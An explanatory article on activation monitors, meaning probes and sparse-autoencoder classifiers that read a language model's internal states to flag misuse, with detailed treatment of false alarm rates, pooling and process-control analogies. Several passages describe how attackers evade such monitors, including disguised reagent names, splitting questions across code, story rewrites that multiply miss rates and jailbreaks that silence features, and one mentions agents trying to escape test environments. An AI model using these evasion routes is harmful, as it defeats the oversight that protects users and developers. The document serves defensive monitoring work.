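# Runtime activation monitors with controlled false alarm rates and tolerance to drift

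## What an activation monitor is and why false alarms dominate its design

An activation monitor is a detector that reads a language model's internal state while the model runs. A language model is a neural network that passes text through a stack of layers as tokens, which are words or parts of words. For every token, each layer computes a vector, often of several thousand numbers, called the activation or hidden state. The model uses this vector to work out what comes next and then discards it. The monitor condenses the same numbers into a single score, where higher means more suspicious, and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold that the developer set beforehand.

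AI companies use these monitors mainly against misuse, such as requests for help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. They train their models to refuse such requests, but people keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around this training. Companies can also have another language model read every conversation, which works fairly well but is expensive. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that it could double the cost of running the service if the second model is about as capable as the first.

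An activation monitor needs far less computation than a separate language model because it reuses activations that the monitored model has already computed. The monitor is usually a probe, a small classifier trained on activations to detect one property. For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on all layers takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Even a small separate language model, with four billion parameters, needs about 8 billion.

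Probes achieve that saving with little loss of accuracy. The 2024 paper *Activation Monitoring* found that simple probes were competitive with strong text classifiers and that the two kinds of monitor made uncorrelated errors, which is a reason to combine them. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues at Anthropic used probes to match the performance of a dedicated classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model, with almost no extra computation.

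So a developer can afford to screen everything. But nearly everything is harmless, and this is where the trouble with false alarms starts.

### From a prompt to an alarm

Kramár and colleagues use the term "hard negatives" for harmless prompts that superficially resemble requests for an attack. One of their examples is a request to explain how the 2017 breach of the credit bureau Equifax exploited a flaw in the Apache Struts software. The model splits this request into tokens and, at one layer near the middle of the network, computes an activation for each token. The monitor receives these activations as a grid of numbers with one column per token. The probe reduces the grid to a score between 0 and 1, in the simplest case by taking a weighted sum of each column and averaging over the tokens. If the score is above the threshold, the monitor raises an alarm; otherwise, the model answers as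 usual.

Developers choose how to respond to a flagged exchange. The strictest option is to block the answer. A milder option is a two-stage monitor, in which a second classifier that uses more compute checks the same exchange, and only this second classifier can trigger a refusal. Most interfaces for Claude Fable 5.1 pass a flagged request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Users can turn this switching off. A blocked request then pauses the conversation until they edit the message or choose another way to continue, according to Anthropic's support pages.

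An alarm can also go to a person. Anthropic combines automated detection with human review when it enforces its usage policy. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes a classifier that detects AI agents trying to break out of a test environment. The classifier may not read activations, but its alarm blocks the agent's action, ends the task and alerts a human.

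The consequences of a mistake differ greatly among these responses. A false alarm that triggers a second check wastes a little computation. One that blocks the answer leaves a student or a security engineer without help, and one that reaches a reviewer takes minutes of that person's time.

### Counting the errors

Error rates are measured per alarm unit, which may be a prompt, a conversation or an agent's whole task. Suppose the unit is a conversation, and a service handles 1,000,000 of them a day, of which 100 are harmful. The monitor raises an alarm on 1% of the harmless conversations and 60% of the harmful ones. These invented figures are enough to define the vocabulary.

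| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful conversations | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Harmless conversations | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| All conversations | 10,059 | 989,941 | 1,000,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of harmless units that raise an alarm, here 9,999 out of 999,900, or 1%. It is usually called the false positive rate in papers. The detection rate is the share of harmful units that raise an alarm, here 60 out of 100. It is also called the true positive rate, recall or power. The two rates together are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold lowers both rates, which means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks.

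Both rates are calculated along the rows of the table. A reviewer deals with the alarms, which are in the first column, and the monitor looks much worse there. Only 60 of the 10,059 alarms (0.6%) are real, so there are about 167 false alarms for every real one.

The arithmetic is general. If π is the share of conversations that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate, then

share of alarms that are real = πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

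When π is one in ten thousand, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Raising detection from 60% to 100% without changing the false alarm rate would increase the share of real alarms from 0.6% to 1.0%. Keeping detection at 60% and cutting the false alarm rate tenfold, to 0.1%, would increase that share to 5.7%. For half of the alarms to be real with detection still at 60%, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.006%, or one in 17,000 harmless conversations.

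The monitor in the table is still useful as a first filter before a second check. It narrows a million conversations to ten thousand, among which harmful ones are sixty times as common. But an alarm from it is a poor basis for blocking someone. If all ten thousand alarms go to human reviewers, almost all of them will be false, and the reviewers will probably start to respond less, a decline known as alarm fatigue.

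Researchers often summarise a monitor by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a random harmful example scores above a random harmless one. AUROC averages over all thresholds, so it does not show how a monitor will behave at the one chosen. For rare harms, only the extreme top of the score range matters, and monitors with the same AUROC can differ greatly there. For example, two hypothetical monitors, A and B, both have an AUROC of 0.98. Monitor A scores every harmful conversation above exactly 98% of harmless ones. Monitor B scores 96% of harmful conversations above all harmless ones, and the other 4% score no differently from harmless ones. At a false alarm rate of 1%, A detects no harmful conversations and B detects 96% of them.

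A monitor's false alarm rate also depends on the kind of traffic it runs on. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for closer study raised false alarms on 0.7% of short, ordinary prompts, 6.71% of short, harmless questions about cybersecurity (such as the Equifax example), and 11.48% of longer, harmless conversations about security. So at the same threshold, the monitor would have a much higher false alarm rate on a tool for security professionals than on a general chat service. Even the 0.7% rate would mean 7,000 false alarms per million short, ordinary prompts. The probe also missed 8.58% of short attack prompts.

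To choose the threshold, Kramár and colleagues minimised a weighted sum of error rates, with a weight of 50 on false alarms in ordinary traffic and 5 on missed attacks. They weighted false alarms more heavily because attacks are rare and they wanted to flag almost no ordinary prompts. The weights apply to rates, and in the traffic of the table, one percentage point of false alarms is 9,999 conversations, while one percentage point of missed attacks is one conversation. In this traffic, the weighting therefore still treats one missed attack as being as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.

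### Monitors in use at Google and Anthropic

Two of the largest AI developers use activation monitors in their commercial products. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that their findings informed the deployment of probes against cyber misuse in the public versions of Gemini. They studied Gemini 2.5 Flash, using probes that read the user's prompt but not the model's answer.

In the Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues describe, a linear probe runs on every exchange while Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes its answer. When the probe's score crosses a threshold, a second classifier scores the exchange, and a weighted combination of the two scores determines whether the system flags it for refusal. Anthropic ran this system on live traffic from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026 as a shadow deployment, meaning that it did not affect what users received. The probe escalated about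 5.5% of traffic. The system as a whole flagged 0.05% for refusal, compared with 0.38% for the first version of these classifiers.

Per million exchanges, that is 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If the probe had refused exchanges itself at the same threshold, it would have refused all 55,000. Anthropic explains in its plain-language account of the system that a first stage that only escalates can tolerate many more false alarms, because users never notice them.

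That account also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper counts all refused queries. Because harmful queries are so rare, the two numbers are probably close, though not the same. If the 500 refusals included the table's 60 true detections, 12% of the refusals would be correct.

The company then took the approach into cybersecurity, where harmless and harmful requests are more alike. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag potential misuse in real time and might block traffic it identified as malicious. Axios, in *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026), quoted the company's warning that blocking "will create friction for legitimate research and some defensive work".

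By September 2026, a probe was screening all traffic to Claude Fable 5.1 and passing anything related to cybersecurity to a trained classifier. Anthropic describes the threshold for these systems in terms of a safety margin, a band of probably harmless requests that it blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. It widened the margin for Fable 5 compared with earlier models. It kept a wide margin for Fable 5.1, citing the model's greater capability, and accepted that the safeguards would trigger more often than those of Claude Opus 5.

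Anthropic's biology safeguards show how many false alarms a wide margin can cause. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August 2026 update meant to remove false alarms cut the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Unless the update also let a lot of dangerous traffic through, most of the earlier alarms had been false, as one would expect from the base-rate arithmetic.

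### The comparison with industrial process monitoring

Factories faced this problem a century ago. In 1924, Walter Shewhart drew up the first control chart for production at AT&T. *A Review of Artificial Intelligence Impacting Statistical Process Monitoring and Future Directions* (Chang and Ghafariasl, 2025) traces the methods that developed from that chart.

Sensors or inspectors measure something about the process, such as the diameter of a part. Engineers collect a record of normal operation (100 to 125 observations is a standard guideline) and compute its average and spread. They then set control limits, commonly three standard deviations on either side of the average. A measurement outside the limits triggers an alarm. If normal measurements follow a bell curve, about 0.27% of them will fall outside the limits by chance, so the engineers know the false alarm rate before they start using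 the chart. An alarm means that something may have changed, and operators decide what to do.

The parts of an activation monitor correspond closely to those of a control chart. Activations correspond to sensor readings, a set of ordinary conversations to the record of normal operation, and the threshold to a control limit. Process engineers were also tempted to add more alarms. The Western Electric rules of the 1950s flag suspicious runs of points inside the limits as well as single points outside them, and Chang and Ghafariasl note that each added rule raises the risk of false alarms.

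Unlike a worn cutting tool, a person who wants help with a weapon may well try to look harmless. Cunningham and colleagues describe attackers who split a forbidden question across the functions of a computer program, and others who had the model call chemical reagents "food flavorings". Attackers can also learn from the alarms. In Anthropic's robustness test for Fable 5.1, an automated attacker gets up to 400 calls to the model, is told when the safeguards block it, and can rewind and try something else.

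Evidence is mixed on Anthropic's argument that a model's internal state is harder to manipulate than its output. Anthropic's two-stage system showed only one high-risk vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. But when Kramár and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack prompts as stories, their selected probe's miss rate rose from 8.58% to 42.46%. Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text rather than the activations, also missed 8.58% of the plain attacks but only 20.65% of the rewritten ones.

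A detection rate holds for the attacks used to measure it, but the next attacker can try different ones. Ordinary users have no reason to work against the monitor, so their past conversations predict their future ones much better than past attacks predict future attacks. The false alarm rate is therefore the error rate that a developer has some hope of controlling statistically.

The other difference is in the measurements. A plant engineer with a few dozen gauges knows the physics that connects them. In a sealed vessel, for example, pressure rises with temperature, so a reading that breaks this pattern suggests a leak or a bad sensor. Activations have thousands of dimensions, and no comparable theory predicts what the 2,000th number at the 20th layer should be for a harmless prompt. Charts that track many quantities at once need an estimate of how each varies with every other, and Chang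 and Ghafariasl note that this becomes difficult as the number of quantities grows. A single activation of 4,096 numbers would require estimating about 8.4 million variances and covariances.

A probe reduces the activation to one score, so a single threshold is enough. The score has no physical meaning, however. A high score means that the activation resembles those from training examples that people labelled harmful, and a person or another system has to read the conversation to find out whether anything is actually wrong.

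## How linear probes and sparse dictionaries produce a score

A developer who has labelled examples of a harm can use them to train a linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of the raw numbers in an activation. The developer can also train a monitor on the output of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call these entries features, and many correspond to something a person can name, such as mentions of living rooms. In most comparisons the linear probe detects more, but with an SAE monitor a reviewer can see which features led to an alarm.

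### Training a linear probe

For an activation z of n numbers, a linear probe has a list w of n weights and an offset b. Its score is

s = w·z + b = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b.

The logistic function p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) then converts s to a value between 0 and 1. Since p rises whenever s does, a threshold on p is equivalent to a threshold on s.

Each training example has a label y, which is 1 if the example is harmful and 0 if it is harmless. Training minimises the average of

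−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p),

which is large when p is close to the wrong label. Each step of gradient descent changes w by a small multiple of (y − p)z, averaged over the examples. In other words, it adds some of the activation of harmful examples that scored too low and subtracts some of the activation of harmless ones that scored too high. Kramár and colleagues ran a refined version of this procedure over their whole training set 1,000 times.

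A probe often has more weights than training examples. Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, has 3,584 numbers per activation, so a probe on it can separate 1,000 examples perfectly even if their labels are random. Developers therefore usually add a penalty on large weights. They also need fresh examples to measure the false alarm rate, because the probe separates its training examples much better than new ones.

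The value p equals a prompt's probability of being harmful only if the traffic has the same mix of harmful and harmless prompts as the training data. Suppose half of the training examples were harmful and p was accurate for them. In traffic with one harmful prompt in 10,000, a p of 0.99 corresponds to a probability of about 1%. The ranking of the prompts stays the same, so the monitor still works, but 0.5 is no longer a sensible threshold.

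Harmful examples are often scarce, while harmless ones are easy to collect. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to detect spam using 1 to 10 spam emails and either the same number of harmless emails or 1,750. For the five best probes, the larger set of harmless emails raised the detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate by 9.3 percentage points on average. When they tested the probes on text messages instead, the larger set lowered detection at a 1% false alarm rate by 3.1 points, a loss that AUROC alone would not have revealed because it still rose slightly, by 0.012.

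The developer also has to choose which layer to read. Developers usually train a probe at many layers and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, which tends to be near the middle of the network. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) chose layer 31 of 80 in Llama-3.3-70B. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found that layer 20 of 42 worked best in Gemma-2-9B.

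### Pooling the tokens of a prompt

Pooling, the rule for reducing a prompt's activations to one score, determines much of what a probe misses. Suppose two prompts have 200 tokens each. The harmful one contains a ten-token request whose tokens score 4 each, and its other 190 tokens score −2 each. The harmless one has one alarming word that scores 4, and its other tokens score −2 each.

| Pooling rule | Score of the prompt | Harmful prompt | Harmless prompt |
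|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | average of all token scores | −1.70 | −1.97 |
| Last token | score of the final token | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Maximum | highest token score | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| Maximum of rolling means | highest average over 10 neighbouring tokens | 4.00 | −1.40 |
| Attention | average with learned weights | 3.32 | 0.56 |

Mean pooling dilutes a short request in a long text. The two prompts differ by only 0.27, which ordinary variation between prompts could easily exceed. Max pooling picks up the request but cannot distinguish it from a single alarming word, which a longer harmless prompt is more likely to contain. It also misses harm that appears only when many unremarkable tokens are combined.

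Last-token pooling works only if the model has carried the relevant information to the end of the prompt. Each token's activation can draw on all the tokens before it, so this is possible, but it did not happen in the invented prompt. A rolling mean, which smooths over neighboring tokens, separates the two prompts well here because its window happens to be as long as the request.

Attention pooling learns which tokens should count. The probe has two vectors, v for scoring the tokens and q for weighting them:

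s = Σₜ aₜ (v·zₜ), with aₜ = exp(q·zₜ) / Σᵤ exp(q·zᵤ).

In the table, q·z is assumed to be 5 higher for the tokens that score 4, so each of them has e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other token. This extra weight is still too little in very long prompts. If the same ten-token request were in a prompt of 20,000 tokens, the attention score would fall from 3.32 to −1.59. Kramár and colleagues found that mean and attention pooling missed most attacks hidden in very long prompts, while some variants of the maximum raised far too many false alarms on such prompts.

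The choice of pooling rule matters less on shorter texts. McKenzie and colleagues compared six rules for detecting high-stakes conversations, and attention did best overall, though only slightly better than the mean. Last-token pooling did consistently poorly. The two rules based on a maximum nearly matched the best ones on a set of medical dialogues, probably because specific words determine whether those dialogues are high-stakes.

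They also found weaknesses in their attention probe by writing difficult prompts by hand. It flagged a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors, but stopped flagging it when they deleted the word "emergency". A request for instructions on harassing people scored lower when it followed a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona. Calling money laundering "responsible" could also mislead the probe.

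### Detection at a 1% false alarm rate

The study by McKenzie and colleagues is also a good test of how informative a strong AUROC is. They call a conversation high-stakes if its text indicates that it could lead to significant harm, for example because a user is asking for medical or investment advice. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the training examples. The six test sets came from other sources and included medical records, chatbot conversations and requests for an AI system to use tools. GPT-4o also labelled the test sets, and the researchers discarded ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

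The probes reached a mean AUROC above 0.91, comparable to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters prompted or trained for the task. An attention probe needs about a millionth of the computation of the 8-billion-parameter model. But at a false alarm rate of 1%, the best probe detected only 43% of high-stakes cases, and the best language-model monitor 55%. The researchers concluded that neither probes nor most of the language models could serve as the only monitor where a false alarm directly affects a user.

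High-stakes conversations are much more common than attacks, so a larger share of the alarms would be real at these rates. If 1% of a service's conversations were high-stakes, 30% of the probe's alarms would be real, compared with 36% for the language model. But the probe's 43% detection rate is imprecise, and probably optimistic for real traffic, which includes the ambiguous cases that the researchers removed. The smallest test set has 86 examples, only 43 of them low-stakes, so a single false alarm there would exceed the 1% limit.

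Training the probe on examples from the service itself helps a lot. Adding just 32 improved its AUROC, and with more it outperformed the best prompted language model, Llama-3.3-70B. The language models did not get the same extra training, and might have matched the probe if they had.

For developers who can spare some extra computation, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (Tillman and Mossing, 2025) recommends appending a question to the text, such as whether it contains violence, and training the probe on the activations that follow. The paper favours this method because it needs less training data and generalises well. The model has to process the text again with the question, so the monitor loses part of its efficiency advantage.

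### Turning an activation into features

An SAE has an encoder, which computes the features f from an activation z, and a decoder, which uses the features to build an approximation ẑ of the activation. In the notation of *Mood Matters* (2026), slightly adapted, the equations are

f = g(W_enc z + b_enc)

ẑ = W_dec f + b_dec.

The list f has many more entries than z, but the function g sets almost all of them to zero. One common version of g keeps the k largest values, and another keeps every value above a fixed threshold. Training adjusts the two matrices and the two offsets so that ẑ is close to z while few features are active. Each column of W_dec is a direction in activation space, so the SAE represents an activation as a sum of a few of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's strength.

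This training needs a lot of text but no labels. The SAE that Tillman and Mossing trained for GPT-4o has about 512,000 features, of which 64 are active on a typical token. They trained it on 136 billion tokens and then adapted it to chat conversations with another 7.7 billion.

After a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained, a language model names each feature by reading passages on which the feature is active and proposing a description. *SAE-Audit* (2026), a study of clinical-trial documents, tested such names by giving a second model only the name and asking it to pick out the passages on which the feature was active. SAE features passed this test far more often than single neurons or random directions did.

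### From features to a score

SAEs can also help flag unusual activations without any examples of harm, but a supervised monitor uses labels to select features. The simplest supervised monitor's score is the strength of one feature, s = fᵢ. Before g is applied, the feature's value is a weighted sum of the activation's entries plus an offset, as in a linear probe, but the weights come from training the dictionary rather than from labels. A probe trained on labels at the same layer can learn any weights, including these, so it should do at least as well on data like its training data.

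The zeros also limit how many harmful prompts a threshold can detect. Suppose a feature is inactive on 40% of harmful prompts. Those prompts all score exactly zero, like most harmless prompts, so no threshold can detect more than 60% of harmful prompts without raising an alarm on everything. A linear probe gives those prompts different scores, so lowering its threshold can still detect some of them.

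*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) converts each feature to a yes-or-no value and combines a few of these values into a logical rule using AND, OR, NOT and XOR (true when exactly one of two values is true). One rule for sorting support tickets consists only of an OR between a feature at layer 9 and one at layer 41. A person can read such a rule in full, but it has only one operating point, so a developer would have to change the rule or the strength at which a feature counts as active to lower the false alarm rate.

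Classifiers over many features restore a continuous score. Kantamneni and colleagues rank the features by how much their average strength differs between the two classes, keep the top 16 or 128, and train a logistic probe on them. Tillman and Mossing use about 1,000. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes such a classifier for harmful prompts, with a threshold chosen so that at most 5% of harmless validation prompts raise an alarm. The score is a sum with one term per feature, so a reviewer can list the largest terms, but the list is harder to interpret when there are more features.

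A monitor can use a large dictionary with little computation because it only has to compute the features it uses. Running a full encoder with about 16,000 features on Gemma-2-9B takes 59 million multiplications per token. The average rule of Spanioli and David uses 3.8 features, which takes about 14,000 multiplications. When they ran 1,000 such monitors at once, the model kept 97–98% of its normal speed. Computing only some features requires a g that treats each feature separately, which is why Tillman and Mossing replaced the "k largest" rule with a fixed threshold after training.

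### SAE probes against linear probes

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, on 113 classification tasks that ranged from spam to grammar. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, once from five ordinary methods on raw activations and once from those five plus SAE probes. They compared the selected methods on test data. With plenty of balanced data, SAE probes were selected on 14 tasks, but including them as an option slightly lowered the average test result. The results were similar when data was scarce or classes were unbalanced. When they corrupted some of the training labels, SAE probes also did worse than plain logistic regression.

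The researchers had expected SAEs to help in difficult conditions like these, because features that stand for concepts should give a probe a head start. They also tested eight datasets with shifted inputs, which differ from the training data, and SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression. In one task, detecting the phrase "living room", one SAE feature had an AUROC of 0.99 in English. Its AUROC fell to 0.64 when the text was translated into French, because the feature was not active on the French phrase at all.

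In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) were less negative about shifted inputs. They searched for features that indicate whether a question can be answered from the accompanying text. On the dataset used for the search, the best single features reached about 0.8 accuracy and linear probes about 0.9. Both were erratic on other datasets. Some features matched the linear probe on a similar set of questions, and a few did well on questions about celebrities, where the linear probe did badly. Nearly all the features did badly on a set of yes-or-no questions. The SAE contained features suited to these other datasets, but the search on the original dataset did not find them. Combining several features improved accuracy on the original dataset but did not beat the best single feature elsewhere.

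The main result in favour of SAEs comes from Tillman and Mossing, who found that SAE probes beat probes on raw activations in GPT-4o. Their SAE probes used each feature's maximum over all tokens. Their raw probes used either the last token's activation or each activation dimension's maximum over all tokens. Taking the maximum of each dimension makes little sense, because a single dimension usually has no meaning of its own, and Kantamneni and colleagues found that it works poorly.

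Pooling may explain much of the difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues let SAE probes pool over all tokens while raw probes used only the last token, SAE probes outperformed raw probes on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That share fell to 8.7% when they added raw probes with attention pooling to the comparison. SAE probes sometimes do better, but a developer who wants higher detection should probably try better pooling first.

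Probes on raw activations outperformed SAEs in two 2026 papers. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) monitors AI agents' decisions to use tools, and probes on raw activations beat SAE probes on every reported measure in both models tested. It still used the SAE so that people could inspect the monitor. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) used artificial activations whose true features are known. Linear probes reached an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms, with 1 being best) of 0.974, compared with about 0.88 for the best SAE, so the gap is not just a result of noisy language data.

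The evidence for SAEs in 2026 is more limited. In *SAE-Audit*, using SAE features did not reduce accuracy, but the task was making predictions about clinical trials, not detecting misuse. In *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026), a classifier built on 50 SAE features of Gemma-2-2B separated harmless prompts from harmful ones that the model refused, with an AUROC of 0.788. A single "refusal direction", which researchers use to steer a model's behaviour, reached 0.546. But all three classifiers trained for the comparison used SAE features, so the experiment does not show an advantage over a linear probe trained on raw activations.

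*GateWatch* makes the best case for small, readable monitors. On 24 of the tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues collected, its rules averaged 80.49% accuracy, compared with 81.66% for a classifier over all 16,000 features and 83.84% for the best raw probe. But the rules used every layer and token, while the other monitors used only the last token at layer 20. Under the same restriction, the rules' accuracy fell to 74.02%.

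The rules beat the full SAE classifier by 2.57 points on tasks where the answer depends on which concepts occur in a text, such as spam detection, but trailed it by 5.58 points on tasks where the relation between statements matters. Misuse monitoring is probably closer to the second group, since an attack and a harmless question about the same attack mention many of the same concepts.

Most of these comparisons report accuracy or AUROC, which are poor measures of detection at a false alarm rate of 1% or lower. An SAE monitor could still be better at those rates, but that isn't a safe assumption, because zero activations limit what a monitor with few features can detect at any threshold.

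### Features that stay silent

A dictionary entry with a fitting name may still fail to respond to its concept. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) tested this in a small artificial network that represents 22 known features. Researchers usually find the entry for a concept by comparing directions, and Bal counted a match when the cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, was at least 0.90. Bal then removed or strengthened each matched entry and measured the effect on the output. Some entries were inert, meaning they were never active when the concept was present.

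In a poorly trained SAE, 17 of the 22 matched entries were inert, compared with 2 of 22 in a well-trained one. Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2-small, an early language model, where 1 of 7 matched entries was inert. So this fault is common only in poorly trained dictionaries. In the GPT-2 test, Bal looked for 83 concepts and found a match for only 7, which is a more serious problem for monitoring.

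Some inert entries result from how networks store information, so better training does not remove them. A network can save space by giving exactly opposite directions to two concepts that rarely occur together. Comparing directions ignores the sign, so one dictionary entry can match both concepts. But the encoder passes on only positive values, so the entry is active for only one of them. A monitor that uses this entry always scores zero for the other concept, even though adding the entry's direction to the activation still changes what the network does.

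*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) found that jailbreaks often suppress features that were active in the original harmful request, so a monitor that relies on one of those features would miss the attack. Before deploying a monitor on a named feature, a developer should check that the feature is active on real examples of the harm, including jailbroken examples and examples in other languages.

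### What a readable alarm is worth

Named features are most clearly useful before deployment. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that did well at distinguishing human-written text from ChatGPT's, although it responded mainly to full stops. In their dataset, the AI-written texts more often ended with a full stop and the human ones with a space. A monitor trained on such data would fail in real use. The researchers found this flaw through the feature, but they could have found it without an SAE by checking which tokens scored highest on an ordinary probe.

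The names are less dependable for a reviewer handling alarms. In the same study, a feature that identified places in Italy almost perfectly was described as being about the names of researchers. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* reports a successful use of SAEs, but also reports that individual features were still hard to interpret as explanations of behaviour. Spanioli and David have not tested whether people understand their rules better than the largest weights of a linear probe.

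A small monitor does not need a dictionary either. In *A Few Neurons Reveal When LLMs Misuse Tools*, Ke, Yin and colleagues (2026) used single neurons, without an SAE, to detect AI models' mistakes in using tools. One or two neurons could predict when a model would fail to call a tool it needed, with an AUROC of at least 0.895 in all six models tested. But detection was almost as good, within 0.011 AUROC, when they started from a random set of neurons instead of their selected set. A monitor can evidently work well with parts of the network that have no special role in the behaviour, so the features named in an alarm did not necessarily cause that behaviour.

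Like a linear probe, the dictionary also ties the monitor to one version of one model, and usually to one layer, but a probe is easier to replace. McKenzie and colleagues needed at most two hours on a single graphics processor to train a probe once they had stored the activations. Training a new SAE may take billions of tokens, and its features must then be named and checked again. Many models have no public SAE. Tyagi and Heimersheim found none for Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba.

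For most developers, the sensible arrangement is to let a linear or attention probe raise the alarm and to use an SAE, if one exists, to help the reviewer understand it. The explanation may still leave out what the probe responded to. With a linear probe, the score splits exactly into

s = w·ẑ + w·(z − ẑ) + b,

where the first term comes from the named features and the second from the part of the activation that the SAE failed to reconstruct. In one case in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), that second part accounted for 74% of the probe's margin. A reviewer would have seen names for only about a quarter of what set off the alarm. The split takes little computation once the SAE has run, so a developer can calculate it for every alarm and leave out the feature names when most of the score comes from the error.

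## Detecting departures from normal activity without examples of harm

A probe is trained on labelled examples of a harm, so it may miss a harm that nobody has labelled yet. Process engineers face a similar problem, because a well-run plant produces years of normal readings but few records of any particular fault. They usually model normal operation alone and raise an alarm when a new reading does not fit the model. Researchers have applied this method to activations and detected some harmful conversations without training on any. At the same false alarm rate, though, the method detects far fewer of them than a probe does, and it often flags harmless text of a kind missing from the normal traffic used to fit the model.

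### Phase I and Phase II

Engineers build a control chart in Phase I by collecting normal readings, fitting a model and setting the limits. In Phase II, they use it to test new readings.

In *Robust Multivariate Functional Control Chart*, Capezza, Centofanti and colleagues (2024) monitor spot welds on car bodies. They warn that faulty readings left in the Phase I data inflate the limits, so the chart later misses real faults. They also split the Phase I data at random, fitting the model on one part and setting the limits on the other, much as developers test a probe on examples it was not trained on.

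When there are many variables, engineers usually fit the model by principal component analysis. This finds the direction in which the readings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. The engineers keep the first r directions, p₁ to pᵣ, which account for most of the variation, and record the variance λᵢ along each. For a new reading x, with each variable measured in standard deviations from its normal average, they compute

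tᵢ = pᵢ·x

T² = t₁²/λ₁ + … + tᵣ²/λᵣ

x̂ = t₁p₁ + … + tᵣpᵣ

SPE = ‖x − x̂‖².

Hotelling's T² measures how far a reading is from the centre along the known directions, relative to the normal spread in each. The squared prediction error (SPE, also called Q) measures the part of the reading that the known directions cannot reproduce. The monitor raises an alarm if either number is above its limit.

If normal readings follow a bell curve in every direction, both limits have formulas. For n Phase I readings and a false alarm rate α, *Partial Sliced Inverse Regression for Quality-Relevant Multivariate Statistical Process Monitoring* (2012) relates T² to an F distribution, which gives

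T² limit = [r(n² − 1) / (n(n − r))] × F,

where F is the value that this distribution, with r and n − r degrees of freedom, exceeds with probability α. The limit for SPE depends on the variances of the directions that the engineers left out. If θₖ is the sum of those variances, each raised to the power k, and h = 1 − 2θ₁θ₃/(3θ₂²), then the formula in *Towards federated multivariate statistical process control (FedMSPC)* (2022) is

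SPE limit = θ₁ [1 − θ₂h(1 − h)/θ₁² + z√(2θ₂h²)/θ₁]^(1/h),

where z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α. Engineers who doubt the bell curve can smooth the histogram of each statistic and read the limit from that, as *Monitoring multimode processes* (2020) does.

Using two charts together increases the chance of a false alarm, so each chart needs a lower false alarm rate than the overall target. If the charts are independent and the overall rate should be α′, each gets a rate of 1 − √(1 − α′), according to *Statistical Process Monitoring of Isolated and Persistent Defects in Complex Geometrical Shapes* (2023). This is about 0.5% per chart for an overall rate of 1%. *A Data-Driven Framework for Unsupervised Monitoring of Transmission Systems* (2026), a case study at Ford, similarly divides the allowed false alarm rate among five T² charts for different phases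 of a transmission test.

### Two faults in a sealed vessel

Suppose a sealed vessel has a temperature gauge and a pressure gauge whose normal readings have a correlation of 0.95. The main direction of variation, in which both readings rise or fall together, has variance 1.95. The other direction, in which one reading rises as the other falls, has variance of only 0.05. The engineers keep the first direction and leave out the second. Limits at three standard deviations are then 9 for T² and 0.45 for SPE.

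| Reading | Temperature | Pressure | T² (limit 9) | SPE (limit 0.45) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary variation | +1.2 | +1.0 | 1.2 | 0.02 |
| Overheating | +3.5 | +3.5 | 12.6 | 0 |
| Leak | +1.0 | −1.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

When the vessel overheats, the pressure rises with the temperature as it normally does, so only T² raises an alarm. In the leak, both readings are just one standard deviation from average, so neither gauge would raise an alarm alone. But the pressure is low when the temperature is high, which almost never happens in normal operation, so SPE is more than four times its limit.

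### Tracing an alarm to its variables

A contribution plot shows how much each variable added to the statistic. For SPE, the contribution of variable j is (xⱼ − x̂ⱼ)², and engineers investigate the variables with the largest contributions first.

In the leak above, the two gauges contribute equally to SPE, so the plot does not show which one to check. A second thermometer would help. If all three gauges normally move together, and the thermometers read +1 while the pressure gauge reads −1, the pressure gauge accounts for two thirds of SPE and each thermometer for one sixth. The thermometers still contribute, even though the fault did not affect their readings, because it shifts the model's reconstruction of those readings.

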